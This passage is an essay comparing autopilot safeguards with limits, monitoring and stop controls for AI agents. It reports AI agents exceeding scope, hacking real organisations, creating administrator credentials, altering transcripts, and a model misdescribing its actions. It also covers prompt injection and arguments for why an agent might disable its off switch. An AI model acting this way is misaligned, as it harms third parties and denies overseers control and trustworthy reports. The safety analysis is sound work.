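Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a simpler failure in its own tests. Its paper *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the environment.

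In six test runs, models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Four of the runs affected the same organisation, where the model obtained passwords and other credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of real data. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

The instruction described a limit that nothing enforced. Anthropic and its partner both thought the machines were isolated, and neither found out otherwise until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. A missing limit makes no difference until the limit is needed, which is also why the overtightened clutch on the Beech Baron could go unnoticed. An engineer can best find the fault before the agent starts, by trying to reach the outside world from inside the environment, much as a mechanic measures the torque at which a clutch slips. Anthropic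 lists checks of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

The false instruction may also have made the models' behaviour worse by giving them a reason to treat everything they found as simulated. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly specified which systems were in scope. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it on these cases.

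The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, continued its attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it found evidence that the target was real. Anthropic sees some grounds for optimism but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. An effective limit would have stopped all three models regardless of whether they concluded that their targets were real.

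Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, so the six are about one in 23,500. By its own assessment, the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. Press coverage such as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) relied on the company's account. When it published the findings, Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

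### When one permitted action is too many

A weak or slow servo protects an aeroplane because half a degree of elevator does less harm than 5 degrees, and a pilot who acts early enough can reverse either. Many software actions can't be reversed, and the harm they do doesn't depend on their size. An agent with permission to delete files can destroy the only copy of a company's accounts in a single action, and a limit of one action per hour would not prevent this. Similarly, an email that gives a stranger a password can be as short as a lunch invitation and do much more harm.

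One of the Anthropic incidents shows how far the effects of a single action can spread. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library that other computers download code from. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that the model had not targeted. The package sent back the company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

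A counter on the agent's activity would have recorded only one upload, and stopping the agent immediately afterwards would not have withdrawn the package. The library's own security systems removed it. A mistrim also remains after the autopilot disconnects, but it affects only one aeroplane.

Designers can partly solve this problem by making harmful actions reversible. The host program can move deleted files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, or delay each payment for an hour. It can let the agent draft emails but not send them. A fault then does harm more gradually, and a person who notices it before the delay ends can undo the damage. The delay doesn't help if nobody checks, and it slows every legitimate task.

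Another approach is to hide high-risk tools from the agent most of the time. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool an agent can see as authority it already holds, and proposes making a high-risk tool visible only when the task needs it and the agent is authorised to use it. This shortens the time in which a fault could lead the agent to misuse the tool, but a single misuse can do as much harm as before.

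Limits on an agent also have to protect against attackers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. An agent that can read private files and send messages could then leak the files using only actions it has permission to take. The designer can prevent this by withholding either permission, but not by limiting how fast the agent reads and sends. *Systems Security Foundations* concludes that designers must both restrict permissions and use methods that keep instructions separate from data.

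The second premise therefore holds well for money, computing time and message counts, where a total cap also limits most of the harm. It is much weaker for secrets, deletions without a backup and published code. An agent that needs to handle these can cause an unacceptable loss with its first action.

### Narrow tasks

The usual rule for choosing a program's permissions is least privilege, which means giving the program only the access it needs to do its job. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the rule in a 1975 article on computer security.

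Least privilege works well when the job is narrow. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that has to calculate a total cost and then email the result. The agent has only a calculator during the first step and gets the email tool for the second, so a fault in the calculation step can produce a wrong number but can't send an email. The guide also suggests giving each agent a role, such as research analyst, with a fixed set of permissions that someone has approved and can audit.

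HubSpot's Breeze agents, which businesses use to automate office work, are a commercial example. They mostly act on a company's own databases and internal tools, which Staufer and colleagues describe as a "natural sandbox" that limits the agents' effects on the outside world. Restricting such an agent barely reduces its usefulness because its work never required wider access. The tight limits proposed for the Cessna R182's autopilot would barely reduce its usefulness for the same reason.

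### General agents

The main objection is that people want general agents for tasks they can't specify in advance. "Arrange my trip to the conference" may involve a calendar, a mailbox, several airlines, a credit card and a visa application. An agent with too little access stops halfway, but granting access to everything it might need leaves little off limits. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that an estimate of the authority a task needs can be too high or too low. According to *Systems Security Foundations*, an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them.

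A software developer could check a compromise on an agent's permissions much as the older European tests checked autopilots, at both ends of the servo-force tolerance. The developer could run the agent on typical tasks with the narrowest permissions under consideration and count how many it completes. The developer could then assume that a hostile program holds the broadest permissions and work out the worst it could do. If no set of permissions passes both tests, the agent's job is too broad for this safeguard. For a general agent, though, nobody can draw up a complete list of typical tasks.

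Another answer is to grant an agent broad access and rely on it to use only what it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 language models would do so in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had six tools that could each complete the task, three with narrow powers and three with broad ones. To answer a question about a calendar, for instance, an agent might use a tool that read only the calendar or one that could also open emails and files. The researchers made the narrow tools fail temporarily, with faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors.

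Six of the 11 models used a broad tool in more than 30% of scenarios while at least one narrow tool remained untried. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small model Qwen3-8B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was among the three that stayed below 10%. It started with a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after a single narrow tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

This measure is strict, because a person who had seen two narrow tools fail might reasonably guess that the third would fail too. The models also had permission to use the broad tools, so they broke no rule. But the results are still a reason not to rely on an agent's own restraint, because tools often fail in real use. Once failures began, instructions to prefer narrow tools helped only to a limited extent, while additional training reduced the problem substantially. Removing the broad tools would have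 prevented it entirely, but would also have ruled out any task that needed them.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

An agent's restraint can change from one version to the next, as OpenAI's more recent models show. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its intended scope. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so in 0%.

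Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to exceed the scope of its tasks without asking for further instructions. In some tests it also described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to the user.

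Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and "avoiding laziness" when it runs into difficulty, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the new version had become more persistent in completing tasks. Persistence makes an agent more useful when a tool fails or a website rejects a form, but it also makes the agent more likely to try something its user never authorised. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern after tool failures.

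The decision shows that a developer can detect this problem before release and act on it. But testing a model's behaviour gives weaker assurance than an external limit. A slip clutch keeps its setting when the autopilot's computer gets new software, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the version before it.

A result of 0% also does not rule out rare failures. If a model stays within scope in all 300 runs of a hypothetical test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. If failures were as rare as the incidents in Anthropic's records, at one in 23,500 runs, that test would have just over a 1% chance of finding even one. A company that runs an agent a million times could expect about 43 failures at that rate.

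Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a further version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. By then the company had resumed training its most capable systems, without internet access. That restriction suits a model in training, but an agent that books flights needs the internet, so once the model is on sale its limits have to come from permissions and budgets.

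### Authority that widens on request

A general agent could instead start with narrow access and receive more when a task requires it. Helicopters that pair a series servo with a slow parallel one work in a comparable way. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* proposes that the agent's planner should consider the drawbacks of each extra permission and of holding permissions it isn't using. The agent should also be able to give a permission back, and a separate system should make sure that the access has ended.

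Each increase in the agent's authority still needs approval. If the agent can approve its own requests, the limit no longer restrains it. If a fixed policy decides, the people who write it have to foresee what tasks will need, which is the original difficulty. If the user decides, the safeguard depends on the user reading the requests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but a user who approves nearly everything may also approve a request that should have been refused.

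## Can a person stop or overrule a software agent in time?

The last three premises of the argument for limited authority are that the person in charge notices the fault in time, has a way to take over that doesn't depend on the agent, and can then make the situation safe.

### Days instead of seconds

Pilots take about 4 seconds to deal with a failed autopilot in certification tests for cruise, and they took 12 to 46 seconds on average in the slow failures that Beringer and Harris studied. In two well-documented incidents in 2026, OpenAI took days or weeks to find out what its agents had done.

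In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The date Hugging Face cut off access comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

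| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, but staff let the test run continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, and shuts the service down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
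| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI establishes that its own agents were probably responsible |

Hugging Face stopped the attack about two days after the agents entered its production systems, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI made the connection a week later, nine days after the agents had entered. Dubach counts about 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's records from 9 to 13 July, or roughly 150 an hour.

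The alert on 27 June shows that people can notice a problem and still not stop it. The responders traced the activity to a test run and saw that agents were leaving each other messages and using the internal service as a route through the network. The staff on call thought this was tolerable and advised that the run didn't need to stop, so a faster alarm would not have helped. Stopping the run might not have prevented the July attack, which used a different flaw, but OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

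The other incident took far longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the later events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, about eight weeks after it happened. On 10 September, the team emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there opened the email the next afternoon and confirmed the security hole on 15 September.

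OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search its older records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Australian prime minister said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

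These two cases don't show how long detection usually takes. People heard of them because they went badly, and both involved research models without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. A pilot watches one aeroplane, while OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests alone.

OpenAI says it now detects breaches faster. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company monitors models in real time during tests, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said this let it tell the New South Wales government about a later breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than the previous 12 weeks, but 48 hours is about as long as the agents spent in Hugging Face's production systems.

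### When the user is watching

An agent working on someone's computer should be easier to supervise. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they would reject a dangerous one.

Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in isolated environments. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes the experiment. Partway through, the researchers replaced one routine request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after more than 50 requests. An automatic classifier, a separate program that judges each command, blocked 89%.

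Anthropic published these figures when it made the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own files. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them. Adding a human to the classifier would also help little. If the human's misses were unrelated to the classifier's, using both would reduce the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11% to 9.5%.

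Users are more critical of plans than of single commands, and reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes for whole tasks. A plan shows the purpose of the work and requires one decision, whereas a single command comes with little context and may be the fiftieth that day. But people also reject plans because they want a different design, so the figure doesn't show that they would recognise a dangerous one.

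Experienced users tend to stop checking every step and instead intervene when they see something wrong, which is closer to how a pilot supervises an autopilot. In a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, which summarises the study.

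The study doesn't show how many of these interruptions came in time, or how often a user should have interrupted and didn't. The median stretch of work lasted 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. The longest exceeded 45 minutes, and few people would watch a screen closely for that long.

### Four kinds of stopping

A person can intervene in a software agent's work in four ways, and each leaves something behind.

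| Intervention | What happens | Needs the agent's cooperation? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | The host program carries out no more requests | No | Half-finished work, programs already running |
| Revoking access | Online services refuse the agent's credentials | No | Copied data, other credentials |
| Correcting mid-task | The user gives the agent a new instruction | Yes | Everything it did before |
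| Undoing | A person or program restores an earlier state | No | Whatever outsiders have already read or used |

Pausing is the most reliable of these, because the host program can ignore any request from the model. But the agent must not have access to the pause control. In the July tests, some agents gained full control of the machine running their sandbox and could have interfered with any stop control on it. A control on a separate machine, with separate credentials, has the independence that the FAA wants in a backup for the disconnect button.

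Revoking access can work even if the agent's owner does nothing, as Hugging Face showed on 13 July. It is less reliable if the agent holds credentials that nobody knows about. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage. They used it to create new administrator credentials, and revoking old credentials doesn't help while an agent can still issue new ones.

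Correcting an agent mid-task resembles an override, because the agent keeps working. Suppose a user fixes a wrong figure in a spreadsheet by hand while the agent is still making the totals match an old invoice. The agent finds a mismatch and changes the figure back. The user fixes it again, and the agent alters other cells to compensate, much as automatic trim works against a pilot who pushes on the column. It is safer to pause the agent, correct its instructions and then let it continue.

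Undoing an agent's actions works well for files and databases with good backups, but not for leaked information. In the Medicare case, deleting the agent's copies of the files would have removed the data from OpenAI's computers but left the portal's security hole open.

### Stopping halfway

When a pilot disengages a working autopilot in cruise, the aeroplane keeps flying and the pilot has time to think. A software task, by contrast, may have no point partway through where it is safe to stop.

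An agent might be moving a shop's 10,000 customer records to a new database, deleting each old record after copying it. If someone stops it after 4,000, those customers can't log in, because the shop's website still reads the old database. Letting the agent finish might do less harm than stopping it, unless it is copying the records incorrectly.

Database engineers avoid half-finished work by grouping steps into a transaction, which either completes or changes nothing. A trip that involves an airline, a hotel and a bank can't be a single transaction because the three companies don't share a system. If the agent stops after buying the flight, someone has to cancel it and perhaps pay a fee.

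Designers can often arrange the steps so that stopping at any point is harmless. In the database example, the agent would copy all the records, check them, switch the website over, and delete the old records a month later. Only the switch has to happen all at once.

An agent can also mask a problem until a person takes over, as an autopilot does when it compensates for ice. If an agent has been restarting a faulty server every ten minutes, the server will fail soon after someone stops the agent, and that person may not know why.

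Software agents are harder to stop when many copies are running. If a stop command reaches 99.9% of 20,000 agents, 20 continue. By 23 July, OpenAI had received reports that every workload using the family of models behind the attack had been shut down. It then found another version from the same family and stopped it on 29 July, nine days after linking its agents to the attack.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. A group of agents is therefore in a safe state only when the running copies have stopped, nobody can restart them by accident, and nothing they left behind can keep acting or give access to later agents. OpenAI says it is developing a tool to halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, which would stop the running copies but not deal with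 what they leave behind.

### The stop button in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The manufacturer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for anomalies, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The manufacturer must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, though Anthropic's experiment suggests that awareness alone may not be enough.

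The requirement combines the fifth and sixth premises, since the person needs both a control and a safe result. But Article 14 doesn't define a safe state for a half-finished task or specify how quickly the system must reach one. The FAA's autopilot rule similarly gives no reaction time in seconds.

The Act was originally due to apply these duties to listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Even then, many agents will remain outside Article 14, since a programming assistant, for example, is not high-risk merely because it can delete files.

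### Why an agent might resist

A servo may stick, as the Beech Baron's did on the test bench, but nothing in it works to keep the power on. A software agent might act to stay on, because it selects actions that serve a goal and usually can't reach that goal after someone has switched it off.

Suppose an agent completes its task 90% of the time if nobody stops it, and someone stops it in 30% of runs. Its overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. Disabling the stop control would raise that to 90%. An agent that chose actions purely by their chance of success would therefore disable the control, even if it had no fear of being switched off.

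Language models may not reason this way, because developers also train them to behave acceptably. In tests, many current models accepted shutdown, but some at times interfered with it.

Training could create the tendency by accident. OpenAI describes a model that found a way to copy a hidden answer during training, and the reward it received made the behaviour more likely. If a developer scores every interrupted run as a failure, training may similarly favour behaviour that makes interruptions rarer.

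### Learning to ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how to keep a learning agent from learning to avoid or seek interruptions. They imagined a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person has to take the robot indoors, and it may learn from this that going outside is a bad idea.

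Suppose a robot earns 10 points for each completed trip outside and 6 for sorting inside, but rain cuts short half the trips, which then earn nothing. Trips earn 5 points on average, so a robot that learns from what happened will stay inside and sort, even though its owner wanted it to keep going out and come in when someone fetches it.

Two standard learning methods treat the interruption differently. In simplified form, they estimate the value of an action as follows:

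- Sarsa: reward now + value of the next action the robot actually takes
- Q-learning: reward now + value of the best next action it could take

When a person forces the robot indoors, Sarsa includes the forced action in its estimate of the value of going outside, which falls to 5. Q-learning uses what the robot could have done if left alone, so its estimate stays at 10. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa are safely interruptible in this sense.

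Their result describes what a robot does eventually, if it keeps learning and trying alternatives, so an operator can't use it to predict what will happen the first time someone presses the button. It also concerns what an agent learns by being interrupted, whereas a language model could read in a company manual that operators may stop it, and take that into account without ever having been stopped. An agent that is indifferent to interruptions also has no reason to protect the stop control, so it might break the control while doing something else.

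### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch working. In their model, the agent wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the agent off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

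- Taking it at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Abandoning it is worth 0.
- Letting an informed human veto it is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6, because the human blocks it whenever it would do harm.

The agent therefore gains 6 by leaving the decision to the human instead of abandoning the action. For any proposed action:

gain from asking = average of max(value, 0) − max(average value, 0)

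If the human never errs, the gain can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. But the gain shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. The last column below assumes the human is equally likely to block a good action and to allow a bad one.

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Asking a human who never errs | Gain over the best alternative | Human error rate that cancels the gain |
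|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

An agent that is certain gains nothing by asking a person, so any delay or even a small risk of human error gives it a reason not to ask. At 99% confidence, a delay penalty above 0.2 outweighs the benefit of asking.

This is worst when the confidence is misplaced. Suppose the agent is 99% sure its action is good, but actions of this kind are good only 60% of the time, and the human errs 5% of the time. The agent calculates that asking is worth about 9.4 and acting 9.7, so it acts. Acting is actually worth −2 on average, and asking 5.3.

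Human error can also make asking a person for approval worse than abandoning the action. In Anthropic's experiment, people allowed 86.4% of dangerous commands. If they also refused 3% of good ones, a rough guess based on the 97% approval rate, letting them veto the original action would be worth 5.8 − 6.9, or about −1.1. That is slightly better than acting without asking, but worse than abandoning the action.

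A deeper limitation is that the game assumes the agent's goal is to do what the human wants, so a veto gives it useful information about how to meet that goal. If training has given the agent a different goal, the veto is only an obstacle, and the calculation offers no reason to respect it. The game is a good argument for building agents that remain uncertain about what people want, but people still need a stop control that works whether or not stopping serves the agent's goal.

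### What software can do that a cockpit cannot

Software has several advantages that the comparison with pilots leaves out. An agent's host program can record every request. Engineers can restore a damaged database from a copy, while a pilot can't return an aeroplane to where it was a minute earlier. They can also easily rehearse a stop at every step of a task, though no test pilot could try every moment of a flight. For a task of 200 steps, engineers could run 200 copies in a test environment, stop each one after a different step, and check what state it leaves behind.

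OpenAI could find the Medicare breach only because it had the records. Information Age reports that the company was using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes) for similar incidents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, and had told over 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. But records don't reveal an incident until a person or program reads them, and they may be unreliable. METR found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so records need to be stored where agents can't change them.

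Automatic monitors can read the log as the agent writes it. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes a case in which Anthropic's classifier stopped an agent that was about to delete training jobs on hundreds of processors. A person might not have finished reading the command in time.

OpenAI says that its present monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made that judgement in hindsight, and the alert of 27 June shows that staff may not act on a warning. Under a new procedure meant to address this, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging suspicious activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody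 responds.

If the procedure works as planned, agents could keep acting for about an hour after the monitor flags them, long enough for about 150 actions at the average rate in Hugging Face's records. An automatic pause could cut this to a few actions. The pause would act as the trusted fallback, as in run-time assurance. This would work only if the monitor recognised the danger and the task was safe to stop at that point.

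How the monitor responds matters as much as how often it is right. Suppose it catches 89% of dangerous commands, each miss is independent of the others, and an agent tries 20 different dangerous commands. If the monitor only refuses the commands it catches, there is a 90% chance that at least one gets through. If it pauses the agent at the first one it catches, that chance falls to 11%, because a dangerous command gets through only if the monitor misses the first attempt.
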